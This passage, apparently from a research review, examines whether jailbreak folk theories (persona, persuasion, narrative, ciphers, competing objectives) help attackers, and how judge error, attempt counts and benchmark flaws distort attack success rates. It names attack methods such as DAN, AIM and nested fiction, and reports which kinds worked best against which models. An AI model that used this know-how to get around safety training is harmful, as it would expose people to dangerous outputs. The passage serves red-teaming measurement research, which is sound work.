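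Franco nevertheless argues that susceptibility to persuasion distinguishes the models. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44 percent of prompts in these two attacks, and an empty response can't count as harmful. With those responses removed, tree search worked at similar rates on all three models, but persuasion was still about 14 times as successful on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The attacking model changed before the Fable 5.1 tests, which may explain some of that difference, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so the change can't explain the gap between them.

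Removing empty responses may be unfair to Fable 5, since declining to reply is one way to resist an attack. The requests it answered may also have differed in kind from those it didn't. The distinction between persuasion and search isn't sharp either. The successes Franco prints from both kinds of attack all depended on making the request seem more acceptable, so search may have been a way to find a persuasive framing.

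Most successes came within one or two steps. On Fable 5, 247 of 477 tree-search successes came in the first round, as did 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. In that round the attacking model had no earlier refusals to learn from, so about half of the successes seem to have depended on its first attempts rather than on revision.

The models were also weak on different topics. Across the two attacks, the highest success rate against Opus 4.8 was 26.7 percent, for phishing and ransomware. Against Fable 5.1, psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6 percent of the time. Fable 5 was the most resistant model overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7 percent. None of the folk theories would have predicted this pattern, but an attacker could discover it by trying each topic.

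### What a search starts from

Defenders of theories can reply that nobody searches all possible prompts. Even for a random search, someone has to choose a starting prompt and a set of permitted changes. A theory may help by suggesting better choices, and so reduce the number of attempts needed.

Hughes and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reply. They combined their random changes with a known attack that fits the persona theory, in which the prompt is filled with examples of an assistant complying. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the examples cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74 percent of requests from 6,000 to 274. The examples alone, without repeated attempts, had worked on only 6.3 percent of requests.

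*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks, each allowed 100 attempts per request. One made random character changes, while the other used an established method to rewrite the request as a programming task and sent the same rewritten prompt each time. Both attacks targeted three small open models protected by a defense that makes a model assess each request before answering.

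| Target model | Random changes, 100 attempts (%) | Programming task, 1 attempt (%) | Programming task, 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 4.7 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 1.8 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0.2 | 15 |

The programming task and repeated attempts achieved much only in combination. With no defense, the programming task needed a median of fewer than two attempts for its first success, compared with 11 to 25 for random changes. But the answers were often of little use, and the success rates in the last column fall to 24, 8 and 1 percent if only answers with usable details are counted.

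Random changes mattered more against a different defense, a separate classifier that screens requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding them to the programming task raised its success rate from 13 to 57 percent. An attacker would therefore need to know something about the defense to decide whether to look for a better idea or try more variations.

These experiments show that a good idea can reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs, but not that the theory behind the idea is true. The programming task would be an unfamiliar kind of input under the theory of mismatched generalization, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have identified why the task gets past the defense. An attacker could have found it by accident and remembered that it worked.

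Searches that improve through training also need early successes to learn from. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that training an attacking model directly against a target that refused nearly everything often stalled, and that starting with less resistant versions of the target helped.

Programs can also supply and store ideas. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports a success rate of 75 percent on Llama 3.1 70B with a library of attacks proposed by people, 78 percent with one proposed by a program, and 82 percent with both. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) gave an automated attacker a library of strategies and a memory of its earlier attempts. Together, the library and memory raised the attacker's average success by 19.8 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and removing either one made the attacker weaker.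 The useful part of a folk theory may therefore be its summary of what has worked before, which can help even if the theory's explanation is wrong.

### The same attacks in a different order

An experiment could test directly whether a theory helps attackers succeed in fewer attempts. The experimenter would collect a fixed set of attacks and choose a model that nobody involved had attacked. Before seeing any results, people who held each theory would rank the attacks from most to least promising. The experimenter would then try the attacks in each of those orders and in many random orders, with the same requests, judge and attempt budget. Because every order contains the same attacks, one order could do better than another only by putting the successful attacks earlier.

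If m of n attacks work on a request, a random order takes an average of

(n + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

attempts to reach the first success. With 100 attacks of which four work, that is about 20 attempts, so a theory that usually finds a success within five would be valuable. If 49 work, a random order needs only about two, and no theory could save much. The test therefore needs a target that resists most of the attacks but not all of them.

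A test of this view needs to compare a theory's ranking of attacks with both a random order and a ranking by how often each attack worked on older models. A theory might beat the random order only because its holders remember past successes. If it also beat the ranking by past results, it would add something that a record of attempts doesn't.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, come close to making the comparison with random choice. They built a library of 30 strategies from published attacks that use text and images. A language model, acting as planner, chose combinations of strategies meant to complement one another. On 50 requests to GPT-5, with at most ten attempts each, the planner needed an average of 1.90 attempts and succeeded on every request. Random choices from the same library needed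 an average of 3.24 attempts and succeeded on 94 percent of requests.

The planner reduced the number of attempts by about 40 percent, which supports the claim that informed choice helps. The difference in final success is only three requests and could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24). Random choice did so well that most of the success must have come from the library itself. The planner also did not follow any one folk theory. Zhao and colleagues describe it as using the history of earlier attempts, so its advantage may have come partly from experience. All 50 requests concerned illegal activities.

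Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested how well past results can guide the choice of jailbreak without any theory. They used 70 known jailbreaks, 15 models with downloadable weights, and algorithms that choose a jailbreak more often the more it succeeds. After practice on about 9,000 requests, the best practical algorithm beat random choice by 37 percentage points on new requests, with one attempt at each. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded 49 percent of the time, while a jailbreak that was among the best on most other models succeeded 6 percent of the time.

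Choices the algorithms learned on one model often worked on another. Those learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 87 percent of requests to the larger Gemma 3 27B, only two percentage points below choices learned on the larger model. The result was weaker on a commercial model, where choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21 percent of requests to Grok. The requests were also fairly easy, since 44 percent worked on the average open model without a jailbreak. Shukla and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rank the 70 jailbreaks using a theory, so the experiment doesn't show whether a theory does better than a record of past results.

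## How attack success can mislead as evidence

A record of past results is only as reliable as the success rates in it. If story prompts succeed 60 percent of the time and ciphers 40 percent, this may not be evidence for the narrative theory, because the gap could come from differences in the number of attempts, the judge or the choice of requests.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack's success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. If a trial measured survival after two years in one group and after three in the other, doctors couldn't tell which treatment was better, however many patients took part. Comparing attack success rates can lead to the same mistake, because what each rate estimates depends on which harmful requests the researchers chose, what they counted as a success, the conditions of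 the attack, and how they combined several attempts into one verdict.

The term "attack success rate" causes some confusion because most papers use it for the share of requests that an attacker got answered, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts at each request.

### Extra attempts

If each response to a request has the same independent probability p of being harmful, then

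P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

because (1 − p)^K is the probability that every attempt fails. With p = 0.01, the attacker succeeds 1 percent of the time with one attempt, 60 percent with 90 and 98 percent with 392. The model is equally safe in all three cases.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested an attack that leaves the request alone and varies the settings the model uses to draw its response. They drew eight responses at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. The attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 percent for adding an optimized suffix to the request. But they drew only one response with the suffix, after 500 steps of search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the suffixes that the search produced along the way, and we don't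 know which attack would have done better in that comparison.

They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses per request at every setting. About 20 percent of responses succeeded at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with randomness. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeeded and the other 80 never did, the average success rate would be 20 percent, and an attacker would still have only 20 requests answered after 49 attempts at each. If every request succeeded 20 percent of the time, the average would be the same, but almost every request would succeed at least once in 49 attempts. More randomness spreads the successes over more requests, which helps an attacker who keeps trying, even if the average response is no less safe.

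Many papers compare an attack tried dozens of times with a plain request tried once. Chu and colleagues did this when they compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unchanged requests 50 attempts each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, at least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the 160 requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent on that model, but most had scored below 60 percent, which is worse than repeating the plain request.

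The 83 percent is a rough figure, because the two teams used different judges and Chouldechova and colleagues set the randomness twice as high as Huang's team ever did. It still means that an attack based on a theory should have to beat the unchanged request with the same settings and number of attempts. If it doesn't, the theory has added nothing to what repeating the request would achieve.

The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks better. In *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a tree search had a higher success rate than random changes to the prompt with five attempts per request (60.5 versus 43.5 percent), but a lower one with 100 (91.5 versus 96.0 percent).

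### The judge's errors

Judges make two kinds of mistake, and both affect the measured rate. For one response per request,

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

Suppose an attack actually succeeds 3 percent of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90 percent of successes but also wrongly flags 10 percent of failures. The measured success rate will be about 0.027 + 0.097, or 12 percent, and more than three quarters of the reported successes will be false. A model that is better at refusing gives the judge more failures to misread, so a judge that works well enough on a model that refuses poorly can be nearly useless on one that refuses well.

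Anyone who knows the error rates can work backward to the true rate:

*a* = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Researchers seldom measure these error rates separately for each model and attack, though the rates can differ a good deal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both give harmful responses half of the time, and a judge that is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The judge labels 60 percent of one model's responses as harmful, but only 46 percent of the other's. This would happen if it flagged 90 percent of the harmful responses (TPR) and 30 percent of the harmless ones (FPR) from the first model, and 76 percent and 16 percent from the second.

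Two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Judges also sometimes count hallucinated text as compliance, which could inflate the success rates of attacks that confuse the target model with strings of nonsense.

Judging errors are a serious problem for testing the folk theories, because each theory favors attacks that draw a different style of response. A story prompt usually gets a story, a cipher may get garbled text, and a persuasive request gets ordinary prose. If a judge scores some styles more accurately than others, its errors alone could make one theory look better than another.

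Judge errors inflate measured attack success more when each request gets more attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, consider a judge that mistakes 1 percent of failures for successes. If it scores 50 responses to each request and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success on 39.5 percent of requests even when no response was harmful.

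### Eight attacks and three ways of judging them

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge matters. They tried eight attacks on 50 requests with each of three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) and judged the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score. A rubric judge, which is a larger Qwen3 model, scores how specific and convincing each response is, using Souly and colleagues' written instructions.

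| Attack | Theory it seems to support | Keyword matching (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Rubric judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | Mismatched generalization | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Nested fiction | Narrative | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewrites | Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of an assistant complying | Persona | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Optimized suffix | Competing objectives | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
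| Prompts bred by a genetic search | No single theory | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Repeated rewording | No single theory | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| PAIR | No single theory | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Unchanged request | – | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under the rubric judge. When the researchers read Vicuna's final responses to the translated requests, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal.

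The choice between keyword matching and the rubric judge can change which theory the results support. Supporters of mismatched generalization could cite the 96.0 percent and critics the 2.7 percent. The result for the narrative theory is either a complete failure or second place. Persuasion ranked seventh of eight by keyword matching but first under the rubric judge. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between the two scoring methods is about −0.46, so switching between them comes closer to reversing the order than preserving it.

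The rubric judge's scores do not establish that persuasion is the best attack. Persuasive rewrites succeeded on every request to Vicuna, but Vicuna is weakly defended and answered 24 percent of the requests even when they were unchanged. On the other two models, persuasive rewrites averaged 29 percent, compared with 40 percent for nested fiction. Persuasion also had five attempts at each request, while nested fiction had one. The same model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the responses, so it may have scored responses to its own prompts too high.

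These results don't show which judge was right about nested fiction. The classifier may have missed harmful material inside stories, or the rubric judge may have scored fictional detail too highly. People would have to label the same responses to settle it.

In a follow-up on Vicuna, the researchers changed how many responses each attack could use. When nested fiction had one response and repeated rewording had up to 25, the rubric judge scored rewording as successful on 64 percent of requests and fiction on 32 percent. When both had at most five, fiction succeeded on 66 percent and rewording on 16 percent. The number of responses may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the researchers also cut rewording from five separate searches to one. For five independent tries at 32 percent each, the attempts formula predicts success on 85 percent of requests, but fiction reached only 66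 percent. Some requests are much harder than others, and extra tries help less with those.

Nguyen and colleagues then sent each of the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, at the default level of randomness used in the main test. The success rate was 100 percent by keyword matching, 80 percent by the classifier, 50 percent by the rubric judge and about 42 percent by one author's own reading. If the rubric judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false positive rate of only 0.7 percent would be enough to produce its 50 percent. The author's reading suggests that most of those successes were real, though the author had no fixed criteria.

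The study has clear limits. A success rate near 50 percent on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the researchers ran the experiment only once. Nobody had compared the rubric judge's scores with human judgments in this setting. The targets were small models, two of them from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how leading models would respond to the same attacks. Even so, the drop from 96.0 to 2.7 percent is too large to be explained by small samples.

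### Checking judges against people

Souly and colleagues had already found in 2024 that lenient judges distort rankings. They had five people label 1,361 responses to 17 attacks, then compared the labels with automatic scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average, and four other judges from earlier research scored them 0.15 to 0.35 too high. OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low. Their own judge was off by about 0.01 in the version that uses a written rubric:

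score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rubric's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The ranking from keyword matching had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, close to the disagreement in Nguyen's results.

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic alone worked against GPT-4 43 percent of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the responses were empty or incoherent. One example in the original paper looked like bomb-making instructions only because Yong and colleagues had cut it short.

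Defenders of mismatched generalization can reasonably argue that, because their theory is about refusals, even a useless attempt to answer supports it. This argument doesn't work when the model merely translates the request, because the model may never have treated the text as something to answer or refuse.

Automatic judges have improved, but they are still not accurate enough to measure very low success rates. In September 2026, Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six of them with human labels on two sets of responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3 percent of one set and 95.2 percent of the other. Souly's judge came second on both sets.

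A judge with high accuracy can still greatly overstate an attack's success rate when real successes are rare. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection, was right about 85.5 percent of the second set, but only 64.7 percent of the successes it reported were real. Mu's figures imply that it caught about 75 percent of the real successes and wrongly counted about 12 percent of the failures as successes. On that set, these errors nearly cancel out, because the true success rate was 22 percent and the judge would have reported 26 percent. If the true rate were 3 percent, the judge would report 14 percent with the same error rates, and even JADES would report about 6.5 percent.

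That calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the second set left out plain refusals, which are easier to judge. The set is also small and entirely in English. Franco's rule that four of five judges must agree is sensible for models that rarely fail, but it won't help if the judges all make the same mistake.

Companies also use scanners, programs that run a large collection of attacks and report a success rate for each kind. In March 2026, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues) examined a popular scanner called Garak, whose built-in judges mostly follow fixed rules. It compared Garak's judgments with those of a language-model judge on about 23,000 responses from three models. The two disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

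The researchers used another language model to decide whether the scanner's judges or the language-model judge was right. In an earlier check, its labels matched one author's on 93 percent of 200 responses. By that standard, the scanner's judges were right 72 percent of the time and the language-model judge 89 percent. Even with the better judge, some success rates were uncertain by up to 33 percent in either direction.

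| Attack category | Scanner's own judge: accuracy (%) | Language-model judge: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts | 65.7 | 92.3 |
| Grandmother prompts | 75.5 | 96.1 |
| Encodings | 71.7 | 73.7 |

A better judge helped a lot with DAN and grandmother prompts but hardly at all with encodings. Someone who used the language-model judge to compare personas with ciphers would get a fairly reliable success rate for personas and an unreliable one for ciphers. The reference model's own errors may explain part of this gap, since four of its ten false positives in the check against human labels involved encodings.

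### Answers of little use

Even when a model is correctly judged to have complied, the attacker may not have gotten good information. Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks make models less capable. To test this, they sent 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose safety training had been undone, so that a lower score had to come from a worse answer and not from a refusal. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the attacks applied. In both tests, the attacks that best avoided refusals tended to worsen the answers most.

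Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the damage without relying on a judge. They took harmless questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics, and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them, either through instructions or through further training. Then they attacked the models and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ normal accuracy

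and counted only the questions that the attacked model answered. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, cost the 70-billion-parameter model 91 percent of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Its normal accuracy was 94 percent, so only about 8 percent of the answers it gave under attack were correct. The highest loss in the study was 92 percent. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance cost very little accuracy.

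A model newly trained to refuse arithmetic is an odd stand-in for one with real safety training. To address this, the researchers reworded math problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93 percent of them. PAIR and a related tree search then got answers to more than 99 percent, but attacks lowered accuracy by as much as 26 percent compared with the same problems about unicorns and magic potions. That comparison ruled out strange subject matter as the cause.

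Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Subtracting the same amount from every success rate therefore can't correct for the lost accuracy. A theory could be right about which attacks get past refusals and still mislead an attacker about which ones are worth using.

Studies differ on whether stronger models give better answers under attack. Nikolić and colleagues found that Llama's 405-billion-parameter model did no better than its 8-billion-parameter one. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks worsened the answers of Anthropic's stronger models much less than those of its weakest. The types of attack may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the original question intact for any model able to decode it. If an attacking model rewrites the question and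 drops a detail, even the best target can't recover it. In some tests, Nikolić and colleagues told the attacking model not to change the question, but it may sometimes have changed it anyway.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the loss depends on the task. Across all their models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.8 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on those that mostly needed recall. Longer attack prompts caused larger losses. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent on a biology task, performance fell by 40 percent. Success rates are therefore probably most misleading for long, difficult requests, which may be where attackers need the most help.

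### From shared successes to a theory

Folk theories grew out of the jailbreaks that people posted. These posts show which attacks are common among successes, but an attacker wants to know how often each kind of attack succeeds. The two are related by

share of posted successes that use role play = (share of attempts that use role play × its success rate) ÷ overall success rate

Suppose 80 percent of attempts use role play and succeed 5 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent use persuasion and succeed 10 percent of the time. On average, 100 attempts will produce four successes with role play and two with persuasion. If people post all the successes and none of the failures, role play will account for two thirds of the collection despite being half as effective. Readers can't correct for this without a count of the failures.

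Choosing the best prompt from a large number causes a related problem. If 100 prompts each work on 10 percent of requests, and each is tested on 20 requests, there is about a 68 percent chance that at least one will succeed on six or more, an apparent success rate of at least 30 percent. Whoever wrote that prompt will probably have an explanation for its success, even though it is no better than the others. Testing it on new requests would expose the mistake, which is why Wei and colleagues' results on 317 unseen requests are stronger evidence than those on the original 32.

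No study has counted the failures that red-teamers never posted. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They ran every version of an attack, not just the best one. The attack teaches a model a letter-substitution code through examples, then sends a harmful request in that code. On Mistral 7B, the best of 36 versions succeeded on 81 percent of requests, but the average was 16 percent.

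By the paper's own definitions, the best version, which succeeded on 81 percent of requests, left all 26 letters unchanged, so it wasn't a cipher. No version that changed any letters succeeded on more than 28 percent. A paper that reported only the 81 percent as the strength of a cipher attack would have credited mismatched generalization for the success of prompts in plain English. The versions without a cipher served as a control and showed that the code weakened the attack.

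A single success rate can also make a model look safer than it is. Every request succeeded with at least one of the 36 versions, including the 19 percent that the best version missed. Maple and colleagues found the same pattern with PAIR, which comes with three templates. After three rounds on Mistral 7B, role play succeeded on 53 percent of requests, logical appeal on 55 percent, an appeal to authority on 69 percent, and at least one of them on 88 percent. They conclude that different templates work on different requests, but the gain might just reflect extra attempts, since three independent runs of the authority template alone could have reached as much as 97 percent.

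Some of the requests in these tests aren't harmful. Chu's collection of 160 questions, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used for their 83 percent figure, includes some that ask for tips on adult dating apps or ask how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31 percent of the collection without any attack. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules against such uses. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests, they found one clear violation of the rules, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed.

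Souly and colleagues found other flaws in popular collections. One question asks for a cancer diagnosis without listing any symptoms. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so if an attack happens to suit that subject, its success there gets counted many times. The 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used are a subset of AdvBench chosen to avoid near-duplicates. Harmless requests raise the success rate of every attack, including those based on a false theory. Researchers can remove most of them by sending each request without an attack and dropping those that the model answers.

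Even a real success on a harmful request may fit several theories, as the grandmother prompt does. Professionals often combine attacks too. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues studied came from experienced red-teamers, and by the paper's labels, 17 of the 28 use more than one mechanism, such as a cipher together with a persona. PAIR's attacking model may use emotional pressure, fiction and role play while working on a single request, so supporters of the persuasion, narrative and persona theories could all claim its successes.

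### What one success can prove

Red-teamers can fairly reply that they aren't trying to measure anything. Much of their work aims to show that a model can do something its developer thought it wouldn't, and a single harmful response is enough for that. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming and criticize only comparisons of success rates. An expert can read one response closely, which removes most of the doubt about the judge. The number of earlier attempts and unposted failures doesn't matter either, because the weakness exists regardless.

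Refusals are much weaker evidence. A model that gives a harmful response 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of refusing 100 times in a row (0.97^100). A developer who sees 100 refusals therefore can't safely conclude that the true rate is below 3 percent, and an attacker with thousands of attempts could exploit even a much smaller rate.

A single successful attack rarely shows why it worked, but it can be strong evidence against a theory that predicted it would fail. For example, if a model failed every harmless test in some cipher and then gave a correct, detailed answer to a harmful request in the same cipher, supporters of mismatched generalization would have to explain that response.

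## What prompt features and model internals predict

Red-teamers group attacks by what a person notices in them, such as a story, a character or a cipher. But how similar two prompts look may not indicate whether they work for the same reason. If the folk theories' groupings are correct, the attacks in each group should work for the same reason, and someone who knows that reason should be able to predict success before seeing the model's response.

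Researchers' own categories don't settle whether the groups are right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, sort attacks into seven types, each meant to have its own mechanism. They group ciphers with low-resource languages as attacks on flaws in particular models, a category close to mismatched generalization. But they also group DAN with Zeng's persuasive prompts as strategies designed by people, although the persona and persuasion theories explain them differently. They classify PAIR as an attack written by another model, which describes how the attacker produced the prompt but not why the target complied. Xu and colleagues do warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses.

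### Thirty-seven features of a prompt

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, tried to find out which features of a prompt affect the response. They inserted each of 50 harmful requests into each of 100 ready-made attack templates and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, for 35,000 attempts. Six of the models have downloadable weights, and the newest of the seven is a version of GPT-4o from October 2024.

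The researchers labeled each prompt with 37 features that a person could check by reading it. They used simple rules to measure features such as length and the number of languages, and GPT-4o to label features of meaning and style, such as a commanding tone or a "positive character", where the prompt gives someone idealized good qualities. They also used a language model to sort the responses into harmful answers, warnings, refusals, positive guidance and neutral answers.

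A feature can correlate with success without causing it. For example, if templates with an admirable character also tend to be long, the character will correlate with success even if only length matters. Pan and colleagues used a causal discovery method, which is meant to infer causes from correlations. It searches for a network of arrows between features and responses, with no loops, that reconstructs the data well. A feature with an arrow straight to harmful answers counts as a direct cause, and one that acts through other features counts as an indirect cause. The researchers used prior knowledge to narrow 1,764 possible arrows to 628, and the method kept 213 of those.

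They identify a positive character and the number of steps in the task as the main drivers of success. They also list five leading direct causes of each kind of response. The table shows where the five causes of harmful answers appear on the other lists.

| Feature | Harmful answer | Warning | Refusal | Positive guidance | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
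| Number of task steps | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Background setting for the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of background information | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Some form of encoding | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Harmful answers and warnings have the same five listed causes, and refusals share four of them. The lists can overlap this much because they don't give the direction of an effect, which an attacker needs to know. A positive character, for example, could make harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. The lists also rank causes by how often they occur with the response, so they don't show which effects are largest.

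The finding about positive characters supports the persona theory, but not the version most attackers use. Someone inspired by DAN would look for a character with no scruples. Pan and colleagues included separate features for negative characters and for instructions to answer contrary to the norm, and neither is among the leading causes of harmful answers. This counts against Nardo's claim that a model's training makes the opposite of its usual character easy to bring out. The finding also fits the persuasion theory, because an admirable expert makes a request seem respectable.

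The number of steps fits the theory of competing objectives, since each step is another instruction to follow. It fits equally well with Shida and colleagues' suggestion that several tasks at once overload a model's reasoning about safety. The narrative theory gets little support, because none of the lists includes a request for creative writing.

### Testing the causes by rewriting prompts

Pan and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the features they had identified. This is a better test than the network of arrows because it changes the prompts and measures what happens. On their own prompts, the success rate rose from 23.7 to 28.0 percent for a Qwen model and from 14.3 to 15.1 percent for Llama 3. On a public benchmark, it rose from 11.0 to 26.8 percent for Baichuan2 but only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent for Llama 3.

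The rewritten prompts were slightly longer, so the researchers also tried adding meaningless filler of about the same length. For the Qwen model, filler raised the rate to 24.7 percent at most, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, almost any sensible rewrite might do better than filler. Strengthening features that were not on the list of causes would have tested whether the analysis had picked the right features.

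In one example from Pan and colleagues, the original prompt already asked for a compliant opening, and the rewrite added an instruction about how to end the answer. They credit the extra step for the attack's success. The theory of competing objectives would explain that success equally well as the result of added pressure to follow instructions.

The 35,000 attempts are also less evidence than they seem. Most of the features belong to the template, so all 350 attempts with a template have nearly the same features. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

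effective number = attempts ÷ [1 + (attempts per template − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ were 0.3, the 35,000 attempts would be about as informative as 330 independent ones. If every attempt with a given template had the same result, they would be only as informative as 100, which is a small number for separating the effects of 37 features, especially when templates combine many features.

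The number of links also depends on the method used to find them. Pan's network has 213 links, while two standard methods found 174 and 381 in the same data. Each network contains all the links in the smaller ones. When the researchers randomized the connection between features and responses, the number of links fell from 213 to 78. This confirms that the features are related to the responses, but it doesn't show that the links are causal, because randomizing would also remove an ordinary correlation.

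Pan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the prompt what kind of response the model would give, and its average precision exceeded 0.9 on 5,000 attempts set aside for testing. They balanced the training and test sets by kind of response, not by template. With 350 attempts per template, nearly every template would have appeared in both sets, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier would work on templates it wasn't trained on.

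Some of the requests are far from what most red-teamers mean by harmful. One asks whether a pop singer was involved in a scandal, and the response that counted as harmful insulted him. The classification instructions called for evaluating responses from the perspective of Chinese laws and values. A positive character may help draw out an offensive opinion but be of little use for obtaining dangerous instructions. More generally, models produced the template labels, the response labels and the links, so errors at one stage could affect the next.

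### Predicting success from a model's internal state

A model's activations may contain information about a prompt that its readable features miss. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

P(success) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The classifier applies the sigmoid function to w · h + b to produce a probability, where h is the vector of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Ri and colleagues used this kind of classifier to predict refusals from the first token of a model's reasoning.

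In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which attempts succeeded on five models with downloadable weights. These results, which they collected before training any probes, showed how much the best attack depends on the target model.

| Target model | Median success rate across attacks (%) | Most successful attack | Its success rate (%) |
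|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4 | Encyclopedia article with a title | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | Developer mode | 40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Compliant opening | 14 |
| Ministral 8B | 26 | AIM | over 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | Compliant opening | over 60 |

Supporters of the broad narrative theory could cite Gemma, persona theorists could cite Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and supporters of competing objectives could cite Llama 3.2 and Qwen. None of the theories predicts which attack will work best on which model. Even the two Llama models, which come from the same developer, have different best attacks.

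The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Probes that averaged the activations over all layers were more than 80 percent accurate on the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70 percent accurate on the other two. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome before the response begins.

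It is less clear what that information is. The training and test data contained the same kinds of attack, and a probe could do well just by recognizing which kind it was given. Suppose one attack works 90 percent of the time, another works 10 percent, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that identifies the attack and always predicts its usual result will be right 90 percent of the time without learning anything about why either attack works.

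Kirch and colleagues trained probes on data that left out one attack, then tested them on that attack, repeating this for each of the ten most successful attacks. Accuracy on the omitted attack typically averaged under 70 percent and often fell below chance, and only a small share of the probes exceeded 80 percent. The probes did better on Ministral, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

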